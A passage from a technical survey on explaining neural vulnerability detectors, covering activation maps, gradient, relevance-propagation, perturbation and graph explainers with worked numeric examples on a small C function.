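| Grad-CAM before step 4, both networks | 0.1 | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| Actual contribution with sum pooling | 0.1 | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| Actual contribution with maximum pooling | −1.2 | 4.5 | 0 |

With maximum pooling, position 1 lowered the score by 1.2, yet it appears as weak evidence for a vulnerability. Position 3 contributed nothing but gets a negative value. To fix this, Draelos and Carin propose HiResCAM, which multiplies each value by its own gradient instead of the average. The last row of the table shows the result. In their experiments on photographs, Grad-CAM often highlighted larger and smoother regions than the network actually used.

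This matters for code because the convolutional detectors that have used activation maps, including Russell's and VulCNN, rely on maximum pooling.

### The red overlay of Russell and colleagues

Russell and colleagues published one of the earliest activation maps for a vulnerability detector, a screenshot of a flagged function with the map overlaid on the code in red. They present it as a way to understand why the detector makes its decisions. The map is easy to trace back to the source because each position in a feature map corresponds to a window of nine tokens. However, the colour at a token can still come from its neighbours, and a window often spans two lines.

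The paper cites CAM but gives no formula, so it is unclear how the 512 maps were combined. Its network doesn't meet CAM's condition, since it uses max pooling and has two hidden layers before the output. The paper's best detector on real code dropped those layers and passed the pooled numbers to a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, which raised the F1 score from 0.540 to 0.566. A random forest has no useful gradients, so Grad-CAM can't explain its predictions, and a map taken from the convolutional part can show only which patterns were present.

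The labels make the overlay even harder to interpret. Russell and colleagues labelled the open-source functions with three conventional tools, Clang, Cppcheck and Flawfinder, so on that code the detector learned to predict when one of these tools would report a security problem. A faithful map should therefore highlight whatever predicts such a report, which for Flawfinder may be just a call to a risky function.

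### VulCNN: a function as an image

*VulCNN* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) converts each function into an image. It first replaces programmer-chosen names with symbols and builds a program dependence graph with one node per line of code. It then turns each line into a vector of 128 numbers, makes three copies of the vector, and multiplies each copy by a different measure of how central the line is in the graph. The simplest measure, degree centrality, is the number of edges at the node divided by the number of other nodes. The three scaled copies serve as the image's red, green and blue channels.

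The vectors become the rows of the image, in line order. Every image has 100 rows, so VulCNN pads shorter functions with zeros and cuts longer ones off after line 100, much as LineVul does after 512 tokens. The filters span whole rows and cover one to ten lines at a time, with 32 filters of each height.

For explanations, Wu and colleagues use Grad-CAM++, a variant meant to locate objects better, especially when an image contains several. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) replaces the plain average in step 2 with a weighted sum of the positive gradients only. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) argues that the weights make little difference and that the change comes from leaving out the negative gradients. In the example with maximum pooling, leaving them out removes the second feature map and produces a heatmap proportional to (1, 3, 0). Position 1 is then coloured at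 a third of the maximum intensity, even though it lowered the score.

Each row is a line of code, so the heatmap needs little conversion to show which lines matter. But a filter that covers ten lines gives one value for the whole group, and its map has only 91 positions for 100 rows. The software has to stretch maps of different lengths to the same size before combining them. A small shift in the heatmap matters more in code than in a photograph, where neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object. *VulMCI* (2024), which builds on VulCNN, tries to make code images more continuous because convolution and pooling suit pictures with smooth contours, which code lacks.

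Wu and colleagues illustrate the heatmap with a buffer overflow in which `strncat` appends a string to a 50-byte buffer. The `strncat` line is the reddest, as they expected. VulCNN multiplies each line by its centrality, which could make well-connected lines redder. Degree centrality, at least, does not explain the colour here, because another line has the highest value, 0.71 against 0.57 for the `strncat` line. The example is evidence of veracity, but only for one function.

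A convincing appearance is poor evidence that a heatmap is faithful. *Contrastive Learning for Robust Android Malware Familial Classification* (2021) applied CAM, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ to images made from the call graphs of malicious apps, and chose Grad-CAM++ because it gave "better interpretability". A method may well produce a cleaner picture because it leaves out negative evidence.

### Nodes in place of pixels

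The same calculation works on a code graph. After the last round of message passing, each node has a vector of, say, 200 numbers. The first numbers from all the nodes' vectors form one feature map, the second numbers form another, and so on. CAM or Grad-CAM then weights these 200 maps and adds them up, which gives one score per node.

Ganz and colleagues applied CAM and Grad-CAM to Devign, ReVeal and a detector for Java code, and Cheng and colleagues used Grad-CAM on four graph detectors. ReVeal nearly meets CAM's condition because it sums its node vectors, but it then passes the sum through a small multi-layer network, so the exact decomposition no longer holds. Devign instead pools with a convolutional layer and a maximum.

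The software shows node scores to a programmer by mapping each node back to its position in the source code. *VISION* (2025), which uses a graph detector, displays importance scores both as coloured source text and as a coloured graph. In a dependence graph, a node usually corresponds to one line. In a code property graph, a single line such as `memcpy(data, source, 100);` has separate nodes for the call and each argument, so scoring the line means either adding up their scores or taking the highest.

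A more serious problem is that message passing mixes information between nodes, as mentioned in the first section. A chain of three nodes from the running example, for lines 5, 7 and 8, shows how much it can mix. Suppose each node holds one number, which starts at 1 for line 5, meaning "small buffer", and at 0 for the other two. In every round, each node replaces its number with the average of its own and its neighbours' numbers.

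| | Line 5 | Line 7 | Line 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After 1 round | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| After 2 rounds | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| After 6 rounds | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

If the detector adds up the final numbers, CAM divides the score among the nodes in these proportions. After two rounds, lines 7 and 8 together get slightly more than half of the relevance, although all the evidence came from line 5. After six rounds, the number Devign uses, the three lines are almost indistinguishable. The map still correctly describes the last step, in which the detector added up those three numbers. But a programmer who reads it as showing how relevant the code on each line is would conclude that the `puts` call in line 8 matters as much as the allocation.

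Real detectors use learned weights and gates, which can preserve differences between nodes. Ganz and colleagues measured the average distance between the final node vectors and reported 1.0 for ReVeal, 0.88 for the Java detector and only 0.21 for Devign. The low figure is a sign of oversmoothing, in which node vectors in deep graph networks tend to converge towards a common average. ReVeal evidently avoids this despite its eight rounds. But even very different vectors can contain information from other nodes, since information can travel along eight edges in eight rounds. Ganz and colleagues also found that explainers often gave high relevance to the root node of the graph, which collects information from the nodes below it.

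Applying Grad-CAM to an earlier layer would keep each node's vector closer to that node's own code, but one weight per feature map would then have to represent more of the network. Another option is to trace the evidence from the final vectors back to the nodes it came from. *Learning to map source code to software vulnerability using code-as-a-graph* (2020) identified "influencer" nodes in a graph detector and named this kind of tracing as ongoing work. Gradient methods that go back to the input, covered in the next section, are a more general attempt at such tracing.

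### Negative evidence and the layers after the map

Step 4 of Grad-CAM hides code that lowered the score. In the three-position example, the third position has a value of −0.2 but appears as 0, just like code with no effect. This is a problem when explaining why a detector missed a flaw. For example, if a length check on the wrong variable lowered the score, the map for "vulnerable" would leave that check blank.

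As a partial solution, Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the gradients and draw a second map. The weights in the example become −0.5 and 0.2, and the second map is (0, 0, 0.2), which reveals the third position. Neither map shows that the 0.1 at the first position is the difference between 0.5 in favour and 0.4 against.

The layers after the chosen one can also cause Grad-CAM to miss evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues describe their weights as a "partial linearization" of these layers, meaning that Grad-CAM treats the score as if it changed in proportion to each feature map. Suppose two filters respond to two different risky calls with values a and b, and the later layers compute the smaller of a + b and 1. If a and b are both 1, a slight change in either leaves the result at 1. Both gradients are therefore zero, and Grad-CAM highlights neither call, even though removing both would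 lower the result to 0.

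## Post-hoc explainers for detectors that read tokens

A Grad-CAM map describes one of the last layers, where every position already carries information from other code. Another group of explainers assigns relevance to the input tokens. Cheng and colleagues applied five of them to VulDeePecker, SySeVR and TokenLSTM: gradient times input, LRP, DeepLIFT, LIME and SHAP. The first three trace the detector's score back through the network, while LIME and SHAP change the input and record the output. The five can assign quite different relevance to the same token even when all are implemented correctly, because they define relevance differently.

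### Two tokens and two detectors

Two hypothetical detectors could use the 50 in line 5 of the running example and the 100 in line 7 differently. Detector A has learned the mismatch and gives a high score only if both numbers are present. Detector B is cruder and treats either a small buffer or a large copy as suspicious.

| Tokens present | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
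| only the 50 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| only the 100 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The simplest explainer deletes one token at a time and uses the drop in the score as that token's relevance. For detector A, deleting either number lowers the score by 0.8. For detector B, deleting either number leaves the score unchanged, so the explainer assigns both numbers zero relevance, although together they are the whole reason for the alarm.

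The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this by adding the tokens one by one and averaging each token's effect over all possible orders. With detector A, the 50 adds nothing if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.4. With detector B, it adds 0.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which again gives 0.4. The 100 also gets 0.4 with both detectors.

Shapley values therefore identify the evidence each detector uses but don't distinguish between the detectors. The difference matters to a programmer because changing one of the numbers would stop detector A's warning but leave detector B's score at 0.9. Single deletions distinguish between the detectors but don't identify the evidence detector B uses.

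### Gradient times input

Each token enters the network as a vector, which in CodeBERT has 768 numbers. Gradient times input multiplies each of these numbers by the gradient of the detector's score with respect to it and adds up the products, which gives one signed score per token:

`r_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i`

This is the rate at which the score changes as the token's whole vector gets longer or shorter. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass and requires access to the model's weights. Like Grad-CAM, it can't explain a random forest. Cheng and colleagues based TokenLSTM on the system of Russell and colleagues but left out its random forest.

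To apply this to the two detectors, let a and b be the fractions of the two tokens' vectors that are present, and suppose the detectors compute

`A = 0.1 + 0.8ab`
`B = 0.1 + 0.8(a + b − ab)`

Both formulas reproduce the table when a and b are 0 or 1. With both tokens fully present, the derivative with respect to a is 0.8 for detector A and 0 for detector B. So gradient times input gives the same result as single deletions here. It misses the evidence in detector B, just as Grad-CAM missed the two risky calls in the previous section.

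### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, addressed this with integrated gradients. Their method starts from a baseline x′, an input meant to contain no evidence, and moves in a straight line to the real input x. It averages the gradients along the way and multiplies the average by the distance covered:

`IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα`

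A token's score is the sum of these values over the numbers in its vector. The token scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, the software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′) and using more points if they don't.

With a baseline that contains neither number, a and b both rise from 0 to 1. The gradient for the 50 is 0.8α in detector A and 0.8(1 − α) in detector B, and both average to 0.4. This matches the Shapley values, although the two methods don't always give the same result. For a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the first input, whereas the Shapley values are one half each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, call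 a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

They also argued that their method follows from a few reasonable requirements, such as that two networks with identical outputs should get identical explanations. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that others later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offer alternative sets of requirements that do single out the method. All of these sets take the baseline as given, and on code the baseline can change the explanation completely.

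For images, a black picture is a natural baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use vectors of zeros, though they acknowledge that these don't correspond to any valid input. For code, Pintore and colleagues give the example of a sequence of padding tokens, which are normally used to fill short functions up to the required length. Neither zeros nor padding guarantees a low score. If a detector gave the baseline 0.45, the attributions for the tokens of a function that scores 0.93 would add up to only 0.48. Whatever produced the baseline's 0.45 would not appear in the heatmap.

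A third possible baseline is the patched version of `save_record`. Only the two buffer sizes differ, so x_i − x′_i is zero for every other token (assuming each number is a single token). Integrated gradients must then give all the relevance to lines 5 and 6 and none to line 7, whatever the detector has learned. With padding as the baseline, `memcpy` in line 7 can get high relevance. Both explanations can be faithful, but the first explains why the function scores higher than its patched version, and the second why it scores higher than an empty one.

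Another weakness of zero vectors is that what they represent can change while the detector's scores stay the same. This happens if a developer adds the same constant to every token vector and adjusts the first layer to cancel the effect. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) found that shifting the input this way changes the explanations from gradient times input, LRP and methods with a zero reference point. A padding token's vector shifts with all the others, so the difference x − x′ stays the same, which is a good reason to prefer a padding token as the reference point.

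### SmoothGrad

Gradients can also fluctuate sharply between inputs that are nearly identical. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, proposed averaging the maps M of n noisy copies of the input:

`M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)`

For photographs, they found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well and that the maps hardly changed beyond 50 copies. They judged this by eye, so it is evidence that the maps look cleaner, not that they are more faithful. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) cites an analysis that concluded the method does not smooth the gradient of the prediction function.

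A photograph with a little noise still looks like the same photograph, but on code SmoothGrad adds the noise to the token vectors, and a vector halfway between `memcpy` and another token doesn't correspond to any code. The noise level therefore has no natural upper limit, and a user can only guess when the noisy copies stop resembling the function. SmoothGrad also doesn't help with detector B, because the gradient for the 50 is 0.8(1 − b), and averaging it over noise centred on b = 1 still gives 0.

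### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the detector's score and divides it among the neurons of the last layer, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons that feed into it, and so on back to the tokens. In an ordinary layer, neuron i contributes z_ij = x_i w_ij to neuron j, and the basic rule divides relevance in proportion to these contributions:

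`R_i = Σ_j z_ij / (Σ_k z_kj + ε) · R_j`

The small number ε has the same sign as the sum and prevents division by zero. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, except for what ε and the constant terms absorb. LRP therefore shows how much of the score each token accounts for under one particular rule for dividing it.

Other rules divide the same score differently. If a neuron receives contributions of 3 and −1 and has a relevance of 2, the basic rule returns 3 and −1. The αβ-rule treats positive and negative contributions separately. *Playing the network backward* (2026) gives its condition as α − β = 1, which keeps the total constant. With α = 1 and β = 0, the two inputs get 2 and 0, and with α = 2 and β = 1 they get 4 and −2. The ranking stays the same, but the second input's evidence against a vulnerability is −1, 0 or −2, depending on the rule and its parameters.

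LRP needs more access than gradients do, because someone has to write a rule for every type of operation in the network. Multiplication is awkward to write a rule for. An LSTM multiplies its stored information by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it to keep. For LSTMs and GRUs, Cheng and colleagues used a published rule that gives all the relevance to the information and none to the gate. If the network keeps the 50 in memory until line 7 because some other token kept the gate open, that token gets no relevance for it.

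DeepLIFT compares the input with a reference input, which plays the same role as the baseline in integrated gradients. At each step it replaces the gradient with the change in output from the reference divided by the change in input. Take a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input gives a relevance of 0. Compared with a reference of x = 0, the output has changed by 1 and the input by 2, so DeepLIFT multiplies the ratio of ½ by the input change of 2 and gives a relevance of 1. Once it has the activations for both inputs, DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients needs dozens. Its results still depend on the choice of reference, as those of integrated gradients depend on the baseline.

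### AttnLRP for transformers

Attention involves two such multiplications, of queries by keys and of attention weights by values. CP-LRP, a version of LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all relevance through the values. A token that only directs attention to another token therefore receives no relevance for doing so, much like a token that opens a gate in an LSTM.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, propagate relevance through both factors. Their method, which Pintore and colleagues applied to LineVul and two other transformers, gives half the relevance of each product to the attention weight and half to the value. It passes the weight's half back through softmax with the rule

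`R_i = z_i (R_i′ − s_i Σ_k R_k′)`

where z_i is the scaled dot product, s_i the resulting attention weight and R_i′ the relevance of that weight. Finally, it splits the result equally between query and key.

In the example from the section on attention, `memcpy` had scaled dot products of 2, 1 and 0 with `100`, `data` and `;`, and attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose the weight on `100` has a relevance of 0.6 and the other two weights have none. The softmax rule then gives the three dot products relevances of about 0.40, −0.15 and 0. The score for `data` is negative because a larger dot product for `data` would lower the weight on `100`. The three scores add up to about 0.25, and a constant term absorbs the rest of the 0.6. Softmax needs this term because it returns equal positive weights even when all its inputs are zero.

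A transformer combines each token's vector with information about the token's position, so relevance also belongs partly to position. *Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier versions of LRP for transformers ignore the positional part entirely. A detector that had learned that flaws in its training data tend to come late in a function would rely on this positional information.

A more basic objection is that LRP's relevance scores depend on how the network computes its output. The formula for detector B can also be written as 0.1 + 0.8[1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)]. In the earlier form, LRP with equal splitting of products gives each token 0.8 for its own term and subtracts 0.4 for its half of −ab, leaving 0.4. In the new form, (1 − a)(1 − b) is zero when both tokens are present, so it receives no relevance. The entire 0.8 goes to the constant 1, and both tokens get 0. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025),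 in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, proved the same point for AttnLRP with the product 2 × 3 × 4. Multiplying the first two numbers first gives relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying the last two first gives 12, 6 and 6. They also built two small attention networks that computed the same function in a different order, and AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of only 0.79.

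You and colleagues then compared explainers with single deletions on BERT, a transformer for English that CodeBERT closely resembles, using two sets of film reviews. This is the average correlation with the effect of removing each token:

| Explainer | SST (short reviews) | IMDB (long reviews) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

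The poor figures for integrated gradients and AttnLRP come from comparing them with single deletions, which are a questionable standard. Single deletions give 0 to both tokens in detector B, so an explainer that correctly gave each token 0.4 would count as wrong. You et al. also removed tokens cumulatively, in order of relevance. On the short reviews, AttnLRP then separated important from unimportant tokens slightly better than CP-LRP, and better than the ranking from single deletions. Integrated gradients did poorly on this test too, so its poor results are harder to blame on the single-deletion standard.

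### LIME

The remaining explainers need no access to the network's internals. They submit altered versions of the code and record the scores, so they also work for a random forest or for a detector that a company offers only as an online service. But they need many predictions for each explanation, often hundreds or thousands.

LIME approximates the detector near one input with a simple linear model, called a surrogate. It creates random variants of the function with some tokens removed and describes each variant by a list z, with z_i = 1 if token i is present and 0 if not. It then chooses the weights w that minimize

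`Σ_z π(z) · (f(z) − w₀ − Σ_i w_i z_i)²`

usually with a penalty that keeps most weights at zero. The weight w_i is the relevance of token i, and π(z) makes variants that are closer to the original count for more.

The user chooses how quickly π falls with distance, and this choice can determine the result. If all four rows of the table for detectors A and B have equal weight, the best linear fit gives each token 0.4 for both detectors, the same as the Shapley values. If π is so narrow that the row with neither token gets almost no weight, the fit gives each token about 0.8 for detector A and 0 for detector B, the same as single deletions. Changing this setting, which many users leave at its default, can thus move LIME from one definition of relevance to the other. Sundararajan and colleagues make the related criticism that LIME's variants may all stay within a flat part of the detector's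 score.

### SHAP and LEMNA

SHAP estimates Shapley values. For n tokens, the exact value for token i is

`φ_i = Σ_S |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]`

where S runs over all sets of tokens without i, and f(S) is the score when only the tokens in S are present. The function `save_record` has 59 tokens if each number and string counts as one, so the exact calculation would need 2⁵⁹ predictions, or more than 10¹⁷. Kernel SHAP, the version that works with any detector, samples some of these sets and fits a linear model as LIME does. It uses different weights for the variants, which theory chooses so that the fitted coefficients approximate Shapley values. That removes the arbitrary choice of π, but most of the sampled variants lack a large share of the tokens and look nothing like the training data.

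Guo and colleagues designed LEMNA in 2018 specifically for security applications, and Cao and colleagues cite it as typical of how researchers explain individual predictions of vulnerability detectors. It changes LIME's surrogate in two ways. Instead of one linear model, it fits a mixture of several, because a detector's score may not be close to linear even near one input. It also limits how much the coefficients of neighbouring tokens can differ:

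`Σ_i |w_i − w_(i−1)| ≤ C`

This suits inputs in which neighbours act together, such as sequences of machine-code bytes. In source code, it would tend to spread the relevance of the 100 in line 7 to the comma and bracket next to it, but it would not connect the 100 with the distant 50 in line 5.

All of these methods also need a definition of what it means to remove a token from code. Deleting the 50 leaves `new char[]`, which doesn't compile, and shifts all later tokens by one position. A mask token keeps the positions but may never have appeared in the labelled functions the detector was trained on. Replacing the 50 with another number keeps the code valid, but the result depends on the number. With 100, line 5 reserves enough space and the overflow is gone, while with 40 the overflow gets worse. If a detector compared the sizes, its score would drop from 0.9 to 0.1 with 100 and stay at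 0.9 with 40, so the relevance of the 50 would be either 0.8 or 0. The definition must also specify whether removing `data` means removing one occurrence or all six.

He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, tested explainers on images, text and security tasks and found that an explainer's settings strongly affect its faithfulness, seemingly more than the network's complexity does. They criticize researchers who choose the settings that produce the most understandable highlights. They also compared plain gradients, integrated gradients and LIME on one detector trained on VulDeePecker's data, using a function that calls `wcscpy`, a risky copying function. One method gave the call a positive score, another a negative score, and the third a score near zero.

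### Searching for sets of tokens

All the explainers so far give each token its own number, which can't show whether two tokens are both needed or either is enough. In *Interpreting Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detector Predictions Based on Heuristic Searching* (2021), Zou, Zhu and colleagues therefore look for a small set of tokens that matter jointly, without assuming that tokens act independently. According to Cheng and colleagues, they search for these pivotal tokens within the code slices that VulDeePecker and SySeVR produce. The search changes the input and records the detector's output, so it needs no access to the weights.

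The search has to be heuristic because there are too many sets to try. The 59 tokens of `save_record` form 1,711 pairs, 32,509 triples and about 5 million sets of five, and real slices are often longer. A common shortcut is to keep only the most promising sets at each size and extend those, but this can miss tokens that matter only in combination. With Detector B, deleting either number alone changes nothing, so ranking single tokens first would give no reason to try the pair.

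The search's result also depends on the criterion for choosing a set. A search for the smallest set whose deletion removes the alarm returns one number for detector A and both for detector B. A search for the smallest set that keeps the score high on its own returns both numbers for detector A and one for detector B. A user with both results could tell that detector A needs both numbers while detector B needs only one. Neither Shapley values nor single deletions fully reveal this difference.

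Zou and colleagues report higher fidelity than earlier explainers, especially where features depend on each other. The two-token example makes this plausible, since their approach should help most with such features. But some of the advantage may come from how fidelity is measured. Fidelity is how much the output changes when the highlighted tokens are removed, and their search selects tokens by a very similar criterion, their joint effect on the output. They also derive general rules from the token sets they find, and these rules describe the detector as a whole instead of one prediction.

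### From token scores to line scores

How token scores are combined into line scores can matter as much as the explainer. Suppose an explainer gives the `50` in line 5 a score of 0.30 and the other seven tokens on that line a score of 0. It gives each of the nine tokens in line 7 a score of 0.05, and each of the three tokens in line 4, `int status;`, a score of 0.08.

| | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
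| Line 4 | 0.24 | **0.08** | 0.08 |
| Line 5 | 0.30 | 0.04 | **0.30** |
| Line 7 | **0.45** | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each method puts a different line first, although all three rankings come from the same explanation of the same prediction. The sum and the mean show the length effects already described for LineVul, while the maximum puts the fixing line first because of its one high-scoring token.

With integrated gradients, SHAP and most forms of LRP, token scores add up to a known total. Summing them by line preserves that total, unlike taking the mean or maximum, so a line with a score of 0.45 accounts for 0.45 of the detector's output. But signed scores can cancel in a sum. If `memcpy` on line 7 had a score of 0.3 and `source` had −0.3, the line would get the same score as a blank line, although it contains strong evidence in both directions. Summing absolute values avoids the cancellation but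 mixes evidence for a vulnerability with evidence against it.

Pintore and colleagues add up the signed token scores in each line and rescale the line scores to between 0 and 1. Using absolute values instead hardly changed the agreement with the labelled lines. Cancellation between positive and negative scores therefore seems to have had little effect on their averages, though it could still hide an important line in an individual function. After rescaling, the line scores no longer add up to the detector's output, and a function with weak evidence can look the same as one with strong evidence.

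## Post-hoc explainers for detectors that read code graphs

A token explainer can score the 50 in line 5 of the running example and the 100 in line 7, but not the connection between the two lines, which a code graph represents as an edge. Methods such as integrated gradients and LRP also work on graphs, where they usually score nodes. Explainers designed for graph networks look for the edges, paths or subgraphs that a detector's prediction depends on.

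Suppose the dependence graph of `save_record` has one node per line. The edge from line 5 to line 7 carries `data`, the 50-byte buffer, and the edge from line 2 to line 7 carries `source`, the 100-byte array. Two hypothetical detectors, C and D, use these edges the way detectors A and B used the two numbers in the previous section. Detector C gives a score of 0.9 only if both edges are present, and detector D gives 0.9 if at least one is. Each detector otherwise gives 0.1.

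### How GNNExplainer finds a subgraph

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, search for a small subgraph G_S that tells the detector as much as possible about its own prediction Y. They measure this by mutual information:

`MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) − H(Y | G = G_S)`

H is entropy, which is 1 bit for a score of 0.5 and falls to 0 as the score approaches 0 or 1. The first term is constant because the trained detector doesn't change, so the explainer has to minimize the second, which is the detector's uncertainty when given only the subgraph. Scores of 0.93 and 0.07 have the same entropy, so a subgraph scored as safe could meet this objective as well as one that keeps the original verdict of vulnerable. In practice, Ying and colleagues avoid this problem by maximizing the probability of the original verdict.

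A graph with n edges has 2ⁿ sets of edges, far too many to try. GNNExplainer therefore learns a soft mask:

1. Give every edge a random starting number, which the sigmoid function σ converts to a weight between 0 and 1.
2. Multiply each edge by its weight and run the detector. A weight of 0.2 lets through a fifth of the message.
3. Compute the loss, `−log P(ŷ | A ⊙ σ(M), X) + λ Σ σ(M)`, where ŷ is the original verdict, A the table of edges, M the mask and X the node vectors. The second term penalizes large subgraphs. A further term penalizes weights near 0.5.
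4. Adjust the mask along the gradient of the loss, leaving the detector unchanged, and return to step 2.
5. When the loss stops falling, discard the edges with low weights.

With λ = 0.05 and natural logarithms, the loss for detector C is 0.105 + 0.10 = 0.205 if both edges are kept and 2.35 if only one is, so GNNExplainer should return both. For detector D, the loss is again 0.205 with both edges but only 0.155 with one. The size penalty therefore removes an edge that the detector uses, and the random starting numbers can determine which one.

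The soft mask is also an approximation. Ying and colleagues interpret the weights as probabilities of keeping each edge, which would require averaging the loss over many sampled subgraphs. They instead run the detector once with fractional edges. If both weights are 0.5, the average loss for detector C is 1.75, but the single run gives 1.20. Their justification assumes a convex loss, which they acknowledge neural networks don't have, but they report that the method usually finds good explanations.

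*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) proves that, in the simple case where the score depends on a plain sum of gradient-times-input contributions from neighbouring nodes, the best subgraph the optimization can find contains exactly the edges with positive contributions. A single gradient calculation would give the same answer. Neither detector C nor detector D adds up its evidence this way.

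### Evidence inside a node

An edge mask leaves the text of every line in place, and that text still affects the score because a vulnerability detector pools the vectors of all nodes, including those without edges. If a graph detector has learned the artefact from the first section and reacts to the name `status`, its score stays high even with every edge removed, because line 4 still contains the name. GNNExplainer's size penalty then pushes all edge weights towards zero, and a user who asks for the top eight edges gets eight that don't matter.

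Ying and colleagues learn a second mask, which hides some of the numbers in the node vectors. This works well for molecules, where one number may stand for "carbon", but a single number in a learned vector for a line of code rarely means anything to a programmer.

### One explainer for all graphs

GNNExplainer starts from scratch for each function. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020) introduced PGExplainer, which trains one network to predict the masks for all graphs. As *Explainability in subgraphs-enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes it, this network reads the node vectors that the detector has computed and outputs a number ω for each edge. During training, PGExplainer converts ω into a weight with some randomness:

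`e = σ((ω + log u − log(1 − u)) / τ)`

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, and a lower τ pushes the weight closer to 0 or 1. With ω = 2 and u = 0.5, the weight is 0.88 for τ = 1 and 0.98 for τ = 0.5. The loss again rewards small subgraphs that preserve the prediction. After training, explaining a new function requires no further optimization.

PGExplainer uses a network to predict edge masks from the node vectors. If message passing has made those vectors nearly identical, as in Devign, the network can hardly distinguish between edges. Ganz and colleagues attribute PGExplainer's poor results in their tests to this oversmoothing. A network trained on typical functions may also predict a typical mask for an unusual function.

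### Walks and subgraphs

GNN-LRP assigns relevance to walks, the routes that information takes through the rounds of message passing. The chain of lines 5, 7 and 8 from the section on activation maps shows the benefit. All the evidence started at line 5, but after two rounds of averaging, CAM gave lines 7 and 8 slightly more than half of the relevance. GNN-LRP divides the same total among five walks:

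| Walk | Relevance |
|---|---|
| 5 → 5 → 5 | 0.25 |
| 5 → 5 → 7 | 0.17 |
| 5 → 7 → 5 | 0.17 |
| 5 → 7 → 7 | 0.11 |
| 5 → 7 → 8 | 0.17 |

A step such as 5 → 5 means the node kept part of its own number. Every walk starts at line 5, so the explanation correctly identifies where the evidence comes from.

GNN-LRP is hard to run on large code graphs because it needs a separate backward pass for each walk. Ganz and colleagues report a median of 333 nodes and 1,132 edges for ReVeal's graphs. If every node had the average number of outgoing edges, eight rounds would allow about six million walks, even without counting steps in which a node keeps its own information. Ganz and colleagues therefore had to sample the walks.

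SubgraphX searches for a connected set of nodes that matter jointly. It starts with the whole graph and removes nodes one at a time, using Monte Carlo tree search to focus on the most promising removals. It scores each candidate by estimating a Shapley value, with the whole subgraph as one player and the remaining nodes as the others. For detector C, adding lines 5 and 7 together raises the score by 0.8 if line 2 is already present and by 0 otherwise. Line 2 comes before them in half of all orders, so their value is 0.4. Lines 2, 5 and 7 together get 0.8. Adding the harmless line 8 leaves the value at 0.8, so only a size limit excludes it.

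### From edges and walks to source lines

Programmers usually want a list of lines of code. To compare explainers, Ganz and colleagues assigned the scores of edges and walks to the nodes they touch, which discards much of the information that graph explainers add.

Suppose GNNExplainer gives both edges in detector C's graph a weight of 0.9. If each line receives the sum of its edge weights, line 7 gets 1.8 and lines 2 and 5 get 0.9 each. Line 7 ranks first only because both edges end there, much as long lines rank higher when a tool adds up token scores. Taking the maximum instead ties all three lines at 0.9. In both cases, the programmer no longer sees that the buffer from line 5 flows into the copy in line 7.

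Dividing a walk's relevance equally among its positions discards the walk's direction. If each walk in the table is divided this way among its three positions, line 5 gets 66% of the total relevance, line 7 gets 28% and line 8 gets 6%. The `puts` call in line 8 has relevance again, although it contributed no evidence. Giving each walk's relevance to its starting node would avoid this, but would hide the `memcpy` through which the evidence passed.

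SubgraphX gives each subgraph a single joint value, so it doesn't rank the lines within it. Showing the programmer the subgraph itself would keep more of the information, at least when the subgraph is small.

### IVDetect and its five statements

*Vulnerability Detection with Fine-Grained Interpretations* (Li, Wang and Nguyen, 2021) introduced IVDetect, which returns a subgraph as an explanation of each verdict. IVDetect represents a function as a program dependence graph with one node per statement. For each statement, it encodes the words in the names, the syntax tree, the variables with their types, and the statements connected by data or control dependence. An attention layer weights these features, and a graph convolutional network combines neighbouring statements into a score for the function. GNNExplainer then selects the subgraph.

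The name features leave out numbers, so they are identical in the vulnerable and patched versions of `save_record`. IVDetect could detect the change from 50 to 100 only through the syntax-tree feature.

With five statements per explanation, IVDetect scored a hit in 67% of functions. Gradients and the attention weights of a graph attention network both reached 59%. Li and colleagues trained the detector on ReVeal and the FFmpeg and QEMU data, then tested the explanations on vulnerable functions in Big-Vul that it had caught. A hit required only one of two things:

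- The explanation contained at least one statement that the patch deleted or modified.
- If the patch added statements, the explanation contained at least one statement with a data or control dependence on an added one.

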